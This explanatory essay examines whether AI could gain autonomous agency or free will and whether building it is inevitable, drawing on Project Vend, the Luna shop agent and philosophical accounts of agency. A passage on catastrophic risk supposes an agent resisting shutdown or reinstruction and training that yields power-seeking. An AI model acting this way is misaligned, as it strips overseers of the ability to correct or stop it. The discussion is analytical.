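# Could AI become an autonomous agent with free will, and does the human drive to innovate make that inevitable?

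## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of computers and robots to do things people usually associate with human or animal intelligence, such as holding a conversation, diagnosing an illness or driving a car. Some writers expect that humans will eventually make a machine that acts from a will of its own because, they argue, humans have always tried to make things that exceed their own powers and will not stop now.

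The claim combines two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether an artificial system could be an autonomous agent or have free will. Philosophers can work on this question about minds and machines without knowing whether anyone will ever build such a system. The second is whether people can stop or steer a technology, which is a matter of history, economics and politics and applies to dams and vaccines as much as to AI.

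The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2026) states the inevitability half of the claim bluntly in *There Is Only One Technology*, a short post that he wrote as a tweet and his AI assistant expanded. He says AI became inevitable the moment someone tied a chipped stone to a stick with plant twine. He describes humans as apes who keep pushing at what is possible, climbing a "tech tree" in which each invention opens the way to the next. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more guarded. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor, or arguably from the control of fire. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) drop the "probably" and predict that the creation of software agents that replace human workers outright is inevitable.

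None of them is quite talking about a will, though. Amodei's "powerful AI" outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works for days or weeks on tasks that people give it, asking for clarification where it needs to, much as a good employee would. A system like that need not have any project of its own. Getting from there to the full claim takes more steps, and they are easier to examine once written out:

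1. People have a lasting drive to build things that surpass them.
2. Whatever that drive aims at, and physics allows, people will eventually build.
3. An AI with autonomous agency or free will is physically possible.
4. The development of useful AI leads to such a system.

Therefore people will eventually build one.

These premises can be called drive, follow-through, possibility and path, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the drive is a passing feature of certain societies, a later generation may lose interest. If follow-through is false, people may want a thing and be able to make it, but still not make it. Human cloning looks like an example, as Barnett and colleagues admit, though they think it is too early to tell. If possibility is false, people trying to build artificial wills will fail, like the inventors who spent centuries on perpetual motion machines. People most often leave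 out the path premise. A pocket calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic but has no goals, and people might satisfy their drive to build things that surpass us with ever better calculators, translators and drug-design programs that have no goals of their own.

Refuting one premise does not refute the others. Proof that no machine could have free will would not show that anyone can halt the AI industry, and a long list of technologies that societies gave up would not show whether a machine could have a will. The conclusion of a failed argument can also still be true. Someone might build an autonomous AI next decade out of curiosity or by accident, even if it was never inevitable.

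"Autonomous agency or free will" must mean the same thing in the possibility premise and the path premise. A defender may be tempted to argue that a modest form of it is possible and then conclude that a much stronger form is on its way. The argument also needs to give a time span for "eventually". Without one, no evidence could count against the follow-through premise, because its defender can always say that more time is needed.

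The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a similar argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and that there is no consensus about how to run the world. He also said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". His first step explains why nobody could call a halt, which the follow-through premise does not. But his conclusion is about who ends up with power, not about free will, and it would hold even if the successors were people with AI-enhanced minds.

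### From language model to AI agent

Most AI assistants today are built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the values slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After enough training on human writing, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, so it can follow a question with an answer. It produces a reply one fragment at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next.

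Predicting text differs from completing a task, so developers add reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test, a human judge or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write down how to do the task. But the training also strengthens any habit that happens to raise the score, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. Amodei compares the whole process to "growing" something rather than building it.

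To turn the model into an AI agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program that offers it tools. When the model writes a request for a web search, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's text. The model then writes its next step, and this repeats until the task is done. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the program also gives it a memory by letting it save notes and read them later.

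*Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs put Anthropic's language model Claude in charge of a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude could search the web, write to suppliers, chat with customers, change prices and keep notes on its balances and expected cash flow. Its instructions were to act as the owner of a vending machine and make a profit, but it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sells online for $15, it said it would keep the request in mind.

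Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes newer models with better tools, including a display of what each item had cost and a routine for checking prices and delivery times before quoting. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still had no way to make payments, so a person checked every purchase, and people had to step in when customers persuaded it of something absurd.

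### What the shop agent does and does not have

Suppose a person instructs an AI agent, in one sentence, to run a small online shop and make a profit. The agent finds suppliers, writes the product pages, sets prices and answers complaints, and nobody steps in for weeks at a time. This is autonomous operation, which means working for long stretches without human intervention, regardless of who set the goal.

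The nearest thing to this agent in the physical world is Luna, which runs on a Claude model and manages Andon Market, a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the firm took the premises on a three-year lease and supplied the agent with a company card, an internet connection and $100,000. The instruction was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna picked the name and look of the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. So a great many choices came from the agent, and every one of them served an aim that somebody else had typed in. (By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.)

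Autonomous operation comes in degrees, and the dismissal in Stan's headline was less autonomous than it sounds, with a good deal of human prompting at the decisive point. The worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the agent, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no step against the worker's contract, until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment, and people at the firm reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

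To be an autonomous agent, the shop agent would also have to act on goals that are in some defensible sense its own. For example, it might begin refusing to stock a certain kind of profitable goods, keep refusing after the owner rewrites its instructions, and arrange the rest of its work around the refusal. An observer might then say that the agent cares about what the shop sells. People dispute whether that would be correct or only a convenient way to describe a quirk left over from training. Everyday language doesn't settle the dispute, because it already seems natural to say that Luna "chose" or "forgot" something.

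Free will is different from working unsupervised or choosing one's own aims. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) says free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions, but not that an agent be the source of its own aims. A human shop assistant has free will even while she spends the day working towards her employer's profit. By the same reasoning, the shop agent might conceivably meet List's conditions while doing only what its owner asked. Someone who claims that AI will "become autonomous" therefore needs to say which of the three they expect, since evidence that AI can work unsupervised for long periods is not yet evidence for the other two.

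### Three ways to grow into autonomy

People often say that AI will "grow into" a free agent, and the phrase can mean quite different things.

Developers might design the autonomy on purpose because they think a shop agent that sets its own aims would be more useful or more interesting. In this case the human drive to innovate bears directly on the outcome, since someone has to want a machine with a will. Preventing this would mean persuading or obliging those developers to build something else.

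Autonomy might also arise in training without anyone wanting it. The office shop is a very mild example. Nobody told the agent to please customers at the shop's expense, and Anthropic, which developed it, suspects that its generosity came from earlier training as a helpful assistant. Giving discounts too readily is far from having a will, but it shows how a tendency the owner never asked for could work against the goal the owner set.

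In the more alarming version of this idea, developers train a model on a wide variety of tasks, and because power and resources help with nearly all of them, the model learns to seek power in general and keeps doing so once it is deployed. Amodei thinks that people who treat this as certain have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He objects that it assumes a machine with a single, coherent goal, whereas his company's researchers have found that models have a jumble of humanlike motives absorbed from human writing. He does accept a weaker form of the argument, in which training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. As the head of a firm that trains such models, he has an interest in the matter, but even the weaker form is uncomfortable for him to concede. He holds that powerful AI was probably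 inevitable but denies that a hostile will inside it is. In terms of the four premises, he grants something close to follow-through and treats the most frightening version of the path premise as a risk rather than a certainty.

The last possibility is that people hand over more and more decisions. The owner of the online shop reads every order in the first month, skims a weekly report by the sixth, and after a year no longer knows how the prices are set. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the firm's AI-run shops and cafés as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), though the Luna case suggests that this is more an ambition than a description. Without any change inside the machine, an agent could come to run a whole company, with no one able to overrule it in practice, and still have no aim except the profit it was asked to make. Evidence of a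 handover therefore reflects human habits and supports a claim about who is in control, but by itself it gives no reason to believe that the agent has developed a will.

### Why this belongs to the debate on catastrophic risk

An owner who dislikes what the shop agent is doing can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. This ordinary software safeguard works as long as the agent doesn't prevent it. An agent with a goal of its own would have a reason to do so, because it would stop pursuing that goal if someone switched it off or gave it new instructions. In a small shop, the worst outcome might be some hidden invoices. With millions of copies of a system as capable as the one Amodei describes, losing that safeguard could be a catastrophe, and he puts the question of what such systems would intend at the top of his list of dangers. An agent that pursued an assigned goal single-mindedly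 enough could cause the same trouble, so disaster doesn't require free will. But an owner can at least hope to withdraw an assigned goal.

The belief in inevitability also matters because it affects whether anyone tries to avoid the outcome. Miessler likes his view partly because it removes guilt and blame from the conversation about technology. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, suggests that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with courage and pride. This doesn't follow, because something inevitable can still be worth delaying, as death is. Even people who worry about superintelligent machines tend to assume they will arrive. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, observes that most of those who fear these machines could enslave or destroy humanity ask how to make them friendly, when one might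 have expected them to ask whether to abandon the project.

Builders can use the belief in inevitability as a reason to go ahead. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders of Andon Labs explain their shop by saying that "this future is coming regardless" and that they would rather run it first and watch it closely. It is easy to sympathise with that motive for one experiment with guaranteed wages for the staff. It becomes a problem when every developer reasons the same way, because each then builds on the assumption that the others will, and people who thought they had no choice make the prediction come true. It is hard to know from what founders tell reporters how much the belief influences them, and Andon Labs might have opened its shop anyway. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom "self-fulfilling", and the same worry applies to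 his statement in the same essay that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable".

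## What makes something an agent, and an autonomous one

People in the software industry call Luna, the program that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an AI agent. A philosopher may expect an agent to act for reasons and be able to answer for what it does. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a conference about agency in philosophy and AI, describes a tension between the two uses, because AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has any inner life or serious moral responsibility. So AI became an agent decades ago in the AI researchers' sense, but it may never become one in the philosopher's sense.

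### From sensing and acting to staying alive

The least demanding definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, such as motors or switches. An agent need not have a goal or a mind. This suits engineers, who want one word for robots, game-playing programs and web software, but the definition also includes a motion-activated lamp. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares it with six other definitions from computer science.

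The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more demanding test, based on how people predict things. They predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, and an alarm clock from its design, which tells them it should ring at the hour set on its dial. They predict a chess opponent by working out what it wants and what it knows about the board, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and it works on chess programs as well as on people. Nobody could follow the program's circuits fast enough to foresee its next move, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can foresee that it won't give away its queen for nothing. Dennett's definition, which List quotes, counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. A stone is not one, because assuming that it wants to reach the bottom of the hill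 doesn't improve on a prediction made from gravity alone.

Both definitions sort things into agents and non-agents. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, instead gives each system a profile along five dimensions, so one system can rank higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. In its minimal form, a system seeks or maintains some state across many situations, and describing it as pursuing that state helps to predict what it does. A bacterium that moves away from poison is goal-directed in this sense, but a pocket calculator isn't, because it gives correct answers without seeking or maintaining anything. In the fuller form, the system works out what each possible action would be worth. If an action *a* could lead to various outcomes *o*, each with a probability P(*o* | *a*) and a value V(*o*), the system adds up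 P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*) over all the outcomes and picks the action with the highest total. A system that runs on habit has only learned that certain actions tend to bring rewards. Psychologists can tell the two apart by training a rat to press a lever for food, then teaching it, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. A rat that pressed because it expected the food and valued it will now press less, while a rat that pressed from habit will carry on.

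Dung's other dimensions concern how a system pursues its goals. Autonomy is the ability to act without prompting and, at a higher level, to behave in ways the system has learned rather than ways its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning is doing one thing for the sake of a later one, and it counts only if the system has learned to do it. Intentionality, the most demanding, is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, and he leaves open whether something less would do. By definition, none of the five dimensions requires consciousness. A system with no goals, such as a robot that picks its movements at random, isn't an agent, however active it is.

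Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, writing for people who regulate AI, rate systems on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy measures how far a system acts without direction from its principal, the person or group it works for. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so changes in a simulated world count for less than changes in the physical one. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new ones without limit, and generality runs from no useful skill to every task a human mind can do. A Waymo self-driving car scores 2 on generality and 4 on the other three scales. The scales measure what a system can do, so a system can score high without having beliefs or desires like a person's.

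Some philosophers who start from biology think these definitions leave out the most important thing. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions: an agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of what it does in its environment, and regulate its activity according to norms. A bacterium fits these conditions well. It builds the membrane that separates it from the water, it uses its own energy to swim, and swimming the wrong way is bad for it because it may die. Barandiaran and colleagues think even simple cell-like systems can be genuine agents. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe the idea behind many such accounts, which is that the parts of a living thing work together to give it control over itself, so that its surroundings don't simply determine what it does.

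### Five cases

The table applies each definition to a thermostat, a chess program, a bacterium, a company and a current AI agent such as Luna. Some entries are stated in the works themselves, and others come from applying their criteria to cases they don't discuss.

| | Senses and acts | Best explained by beliefs and desires | Dung's profile | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality) | Living and self-maintaining |
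|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | Borderline goal-directedness | 1, 3, 1, 1 | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Disputed | Goal-directed, low efficacy | 3, 1, 2, 1 (scores for the Go program AlphaGo) | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Only for simple predictions | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Poor fit | Yes |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | Yes | High on most dimensions | Poor fit | Disputed |
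| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Goal-directed, some planning, intentionality open | 3, 3, 4, 3 (scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | No |

Dennett and List agree about a lot, but they differ over the chess program. Dennett counts it as an agent because treating it as wanting to win helps us predict what it does. List thinks we should call something a choosing agent only if doing so explains it clearly better than the alternative. A chess program can also be described as a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board, with no mention of wanting or choosing. List makes the same point about the thermostat. We can say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but describing the mechanism is simpler and explains its behavior well enough.

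A company passes List's test. Economists routinely explain firms as agents that choose what will make the most profit, and they couldn't explain them by tracking every employee's nerve cells. Its efficacy is harder to score because a company can do nothing without people. It acts on the world directly if its staff count as part of it, but can barely act at all if they count as its helpers. It also maintains itself to some extent by replacing workers who leave and paying its bills, although it doesn't produce its own parts as a cell does.

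The bacterium and the AI agent come out in opposite orders depending on the definition. Luna can plan a product range and write to suppliers, which is far beyond any microbe. But Luna does nothing to keep itself in existence. Other people run and pay for the computers, and if the shop failed, the underlying language model would go on working elsewhere exactly as before. A bacterium has something at stake in everything it does. Asking which of them is "more of an agent" has no answer on Dung's account, because he allows such a comparison only when one system is at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. (Whether agency is a useful idea for bacteria at all is a live question in biology. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) warns that it could distract researchers from working out how cells actually function.)

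Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales produce a few odd results outside the cases they were designed for. A thermostat gets 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and more than AlphaGo, because it changes the temperature of a real room. A bacterium would get the top score for autonomy because it has no principal, meaning nobody is in charge of it. The scales still suit a regulator who needs to know how closely to watch a system, but a high score shouldn't count as evidence that the system has a will.

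### What people mean by autonomy

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to cities that made their own laws. Engineers use it more modestly, to describe how a system operates. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, quote a typical definition for AI agents: the ability to work "with minimal or no human intervention after deployment." Even full autonomy, the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, means only that the system does all its tasks without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise against building such systems unless strict limits on their abilities and reach are in place.

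Engineering autonomy also depends on what one compares a system with. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (Van Lier, 2023) gives the example of self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and controls the robots that carry them out. Such a system looks autonomous compared with an ordinary laboratory robot, but it looks more like a higher level of automation compared with a scientist, who can decide that a line of research is a waste of time.

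In the biological sense, a system is autonomous if it maintains itself and acts by norms that come from its own need to survive. Poison is bad for a bacterium because it threatens the bacterium's survival, whether or not anyone has set that standard. But a bacterium can't consider whether survival is worthwhile, or choose not to eat because another bacterium needs the food more.

For Immanuel Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself the law. Suppose one shopkeeper gives correct change because cheating loses customers, and another does so because she recognises honesty as a rule that binds any reasonable person, including her. Only the second is autonomous in Kant's sense. The first is governed by her interests, and would have no reason to stay honest if cheating became profitable. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito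 and Montefiore (2025) apply a similar standard to AI and conclude that current systems fall short, partly because they lack the self-reflection that full autonomy requires. They also say that these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, which is less convincing, because the AI in Anthropic's office shop gave away many discounts that nobody had programmed it to give.

Autonomous agency, or acting on goals of one's own, falls between the engineering and Kantian senses of autonomy. An agent such as a con artist could have it without recognising any moral law.

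People can easily switch between senses of "autonomous" without noticing and draw conclusions that don't follow. Luna runs a shop autonomously, roughly speaking, in the engineering sense, but that doesn't mean it decides for itself what is worth doing, as an autonomous being does in the Kantian sense. Andon Labs decided that the shop should make a profit. Even if no machine is autonomous in the Kantian sense, because none gives itself the law, people won't necessarily stay in control of machines. A trading program with no moral principles can lose a fortune before anyone stops it. In the biological sense, organisms regulate themselves for their own sake, but Luna's regulation of its stock doesn't show that it acts for its own sake, because this keeps the shop going rather than Luna.

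An experiment suggests that people judge an AI that chooses its own methods much as they judge one that also chooses its own goals. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking. In the last, the AI also set the goal because it wanted power. Participants rated how far the AI and the user had each caused the harm, from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI's average rating was 62 and the user's was 82. When the AI chose the method, its rating rose to 80 and the user's fell to 51. When the AI chose the goal as well, the ratings were 78 and 48, not significantly different from the previous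 version. Just over fifty people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the questions were about causing harm rather than having a will.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Dennett defines an agent as something usefully predictable as one, which has the awkward consequence that agency seems to depend on who is doing the predicting. People need the intentional stance to predict what a chess program will do, but a being that could track every transistor wouldn't. Interpretivism is the view that having beliefs and goals comes down to how well an interpreter can make sense of a system in those terms. Critics think it makes too much depend on the interpreter. Dung draws on Dennett's later work for a more moderate position, that the intentional stance reveals patterns of behaviour that exist whether or not anyone observes them.

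List gives the observer a smaller role. If explaining something's behaviour by its beliefs and goals works well, he takes that as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they think it exists independently of their explanations. On this view, an AI agent whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of goals probably does have them, though an observer who says so could be mistaken.

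List's cut-off seems to make agency depend on the observer again. He denies that the chess program is an agent because a simpler explanation is available, and he suggests that the answer would be different for an AI system so complex that such explanations are practically impossible. But what is practically impossible for us might be easy for a better explainer. List can reply that even a complete account of every transistor would leave out the goals that make the system's behaviour intelligible, but someone who considers the chess program an agent could make the same argument.

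*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one can judge whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, a set of decisions about how to look at the system. It takes four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that whether a system meets each one depends on such a decision. An agent needs a boundary, but there is often more than one sensible place to draw it. Luna could be the language model alone, or the model together with its notes and tools. An agent must be the source of its own actions, but whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the modeller included. An agent must also adapt to its circumstances. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs counts as adapting if only its responses have to change, but not if the rule itself has to change.

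Goals cause the most difficulty. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. The same problem arises when a researcher tries to infer a system's goal by finding a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, for which the system's behaviour earns the highest possible total. A function that assigns zero to every outcome always works, because every course of action then earns the same total. Behaviour alone therefore can't reveal a system's goal, and the researcher needs a further principle, such as Dennett's question of whether the supposed goal helps to explain anything.

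Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, and they seem to go too far when they call the choice "arbitrary". Speed is relative to a frame too, but once everyone agrees to measure against the road, there is a fact about how fast a car was going. Similarly, once people agree that "Luna" means the model with its notes and tools, they can find out whether it sticks to a goal when circumstances change. List's realism is threatened only where equally good frames lead to opposite conclusions. That may well be the case for a thermostat. It is much less plausible for something that runs a shop for months, because most of what it did would look like coincidence in an account that never mentioned profit.

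### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), a philosopher of information, argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that a machine can act successfully without any intelligence, contrary to what most people assume. He thinks language models already do this without understanding anything. They produce text that readers often can't tell from human writing, yet they invent facts and get trivial inferences wrong. One failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Floridi notes that such errors tend to disappear after people find them, so his case can't rest on particular mistakes. He also doesn't think that models just parrot their training text, since they restructure it in new ways. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a more recent lecture by Floridi, describes AI as a radically new kind of agency that can solve problems and have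 serious consequences without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

If Floridi is right, AI could become ever more effective without getting any closer to having a will. That would weaken the path premise, on which useful AI leads to such a will, but most of the practical dangers would remain. A follower of Dennett would reply that once a system's behaviour consistently makes sense in terms of what it believes and wants, there may be no further fact about whether it really has intentions. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, suggests that the dispute is partly about words, since whether solving problems is enough to count as intelligence depends on how one defines intelligence.

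Van Lier objects that Floridi's idea of an agent is too broad to be useful. In earlier work, Floridi and J. W. Sanders described an agent as a system that starts a change in its environment, and they accepted that a person is no different from an earthquake in this respect. Van Lier would rather keep the word for things that have some control over what they do. Her objection is fair to that description, but Ranisch and Salloch report that Floridi and Sanders also expect an artificial agent to interact with its environment, operate autonomously and, unlike an earthquake, learn.

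Her other objection is that intelligence is still involved, because a language model produces a meaningful text only when a person writes a suitable prompt, checks the result and corrects it. The real agent, in her view, is the person and the model working together, and the person is intelligent. This was a good description of a chatbot in 2023. It fits Luna less well because nobody checks each step of its work, although a person did have to remind it of its own attendance policy.

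## The case that a machine could have free will

List points out that courts don't require a free agent to have the power to break the laws of nature, or to have controlled everything that shaped its character, which are standards that no human meets and no machine ever will. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant acted freely asks whether he planned the harm or caused it while sleepwalking, not whether he chose his upbringing. List builds his case for free will in machines on this everyday notion.

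List intends his three conditions (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) to capture what the planner has and the sleepwalker lacks. He thinks that something has free will if and only if it meets all three, though the conditions may need some fine-tuning. What the agent is made of doesn't matter. List quotes Dennett's remark that a person is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts can add up to a free person, the mindless parts of a computer don't by themselves rule out a free machine. The free agent would be the whole system that makes the choices rather than the computer it runs on, just as free will belongs to a person rather than a brain.

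### The three conditions in a shop

Suppose an AI agent running a shop cuts the price of its mugs from $20 to $15 because they are selling badly. To be an intentional agent, it must pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The agent appears to have beliefs, since it has a record that it sold two mugs this month and has forty left, and a desire, since it works towards a profit.

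Some critics reply that a language model only produces words that statistically fit the words before them, and that it may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it, whereas beliefs should be more stable. List answers with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time. This is evidence that the models contain something like a map of the world, though it doesn't show that they have goals. It also concerns what is inside a model, while the shop agent's sensible conduct is evidence from behaviour. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering both its architecture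 and its behaviour.

List thinks that an intentional agent almost automatically has alternative possibilities. Anyone who explains the price cut by the agent's beliefs and goals assumes that it had several options, such as cutting the price, returning the mugs or leaving them on the shelf, and that it chose one by comparing them in light of its goal. Economists use the same kind of explanation for shoppers, and political scientists use it for voters. The explanation fails without the options, because the agent would have nothing to compare. List thinks that if this is the best explanation of what the agent does, there is good reason to believe the options are real.

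Some philosophers deny that free will requires options. Dennett discussed the church reformer Martin Luther, who allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other," when asked to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if he couldn't have done otherwise, because he was the author of his action. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. By List's reasoning, a shop agent that always turns down loss-making deals could still have accepted one.

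Causal control is what separates an action from a reflex. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, List says, her intention is the cause that makes the difference if two statements are true:

1. If she did not have the intention, she would not raise her arm.
2. If she had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would raise her arm then too.

The shop agent has causal control over the price cut if the same two statements are true of its intention to cut the price. An experimenter can check this more easily on a machine than on a person, by restoring the agent to an earlier state, changing what it believes about its sales, and letting it run again. Changing its belief about how well mugs sell would move their price in a predictable direction, while changing a single value in its neural network would probably have no intelligible effect on the price. List thinks an agent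 has control when the factors that systematically change its actions are its beliefs and goals, not its low-level workings.

Real AI shopkeepers have an uneven record here. The agent in Anthropic's office didn't accept the $100 offer for a six-pack, even though it had been told to make a profit. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then didn't apply it for months. If the policy was an intention, the second statement was false of Luna. Luna may have lost the intention when it lost track of the policy, but either way its aims were only loosely connected to what it did. People break resolutions too, and List accepts that control comes in degrees, so these failures suggest that such agents have little free will but don't suggest that machines can't have any.

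List adds a practical point that bears on the path premise, the claim that developing useful AI leads to an AI with a will. People want to understand why an AI system made a decision, and the easiest explanations refer to stable beliefs and goals. The demand for explainable AI therefore gives developers a reason to build systems that meet his conditions. That reason isn't decisive, because developers could also meet the demand with systems simple enough to explain without treating them as agents.

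### Options in a deterministic machine

A deterministic program's current state and input determine what it does. If the shop agent is such a program, then given its state and input, it could only have cut the price, and it is hard to see what its other "options" amounted to. Some compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if physical determinism is true, would reply that a free agent doesn't need options. List can't say this, because he has made options one of his conditions. He argues instead that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another.

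A toy system with four states, numbered 1 to 4, shows how this works. Each is a micro-state, meaning a complete description of the system. State 1 always leads to 3, and state 2 always leads to 4, so each has only one possible outcome. A coarser but equally correct description groups 1 and 2 into a single macro-state, A, and relabels 3 as B and 4 as C. A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, so both are possible from A, and nothing in the coarse description determines which will follow.

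In the shop, A might be the state of having read the sales record and being about to decide on the price of the mugs. States 1 and 2 would then differ in some tiny detail of the computer's memory that has no meaning in terms of sales or profit. B would be cutting the price and C leaving it alone. List thinks free will needs alternatives at the coarse level because our explanations refer to agents at that level, whereas at the level of switches there is no agent that could have or lack a choice.

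It is natural to object that the coarse description leaves the outcome open only because it leaves something out, and that anyone who knew the micro-state would see a single possible future. List doesn't deny that such an observer could predict the outcome. But he thinks that if our best explanation of an agent requires it to have alternatives, the deterministic processes underneath are irrelevant. (Dennett also argued, in some of his writings, that an agent in a deterministic world can have alternatives in a broad sense of "possible".)

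But a tossed coin has the same structure as the toy system. Its exact speed and spin may settle how it lands, while the description "someone has tossed the coin" leaves both heads and tails open, yet nobody thinks the coin chooses. Openness at the coarse level is very common, and most things that have it have no free will. The coin doesn't represent heads and tails as options, and it has no goal that would favour one of them. List's account therefore has to rely mostly on the agency condition to distinguish things that have free will from things that don't. The levels argument shows that determinism in the circuits doesn't rule out options, but it gives no positive reason to think that a particular machine has a choice.

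The toy system also raises a problem about control. If A includes everything the agent believes and wants, the difference between B and C comes from the difference between 1 and 2, which has nothing to do with its beliefs or desires, so the outcome looks more like luck than control. List could reply that the agent's reasons still make sense of its choice, as a shopper's reasons explain why she bought tea even though she also had reasons to buy coffee. This is plausible for close decisions. When all the reasons favor one option, as they did for Luther, the other can remain open in List's sense without anyone expecting the agent to take it.

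### Predictability, chess computers and prompts

*Free will as structured unpredictability* defines free will as "the capacity for autonomous choice beyond deterministic prediction", expressed in decisions that are unexpected but still meaningful. On this definition, a shop agent would lose its free will as soon as its owner could reliably predict what it would do. List replies that a predictable choice can still be free. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still faces a choice each time and makes it himself. His friends can predict what he will do because they know his reasons. If List is right, erratic behaviour in an AI system is not a sign of free will, and an agent that predictably looks for the most profitable supplier may have more free will than one that orders at random.

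The chess computer poses the opposite problem, that free will may be too easy to have. It picks the move that scores best against its goals, which sounds like choosing. List excludes it because a rule leading from each position to the next explains its play just as well as its goals do. But he concedes in a footnote that this reply may fail if stating the rule requires the program's goals. That seems likely for a real chess program, because nobody could write out the next move for every possible position, and the only short way to state the rule is to say that the program picks the move it rates best.

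List also lowered his threshold when he revised the paper. In the first version, from late 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent with choice and control. In the later version, he asks only for "good explanatory reasons" to view it that way, so more systems qualify. He still requires that the explanation in terms of choice be clearly better than its rivals, which excludes a thermostat, but a moderately complex program could pass or fail.

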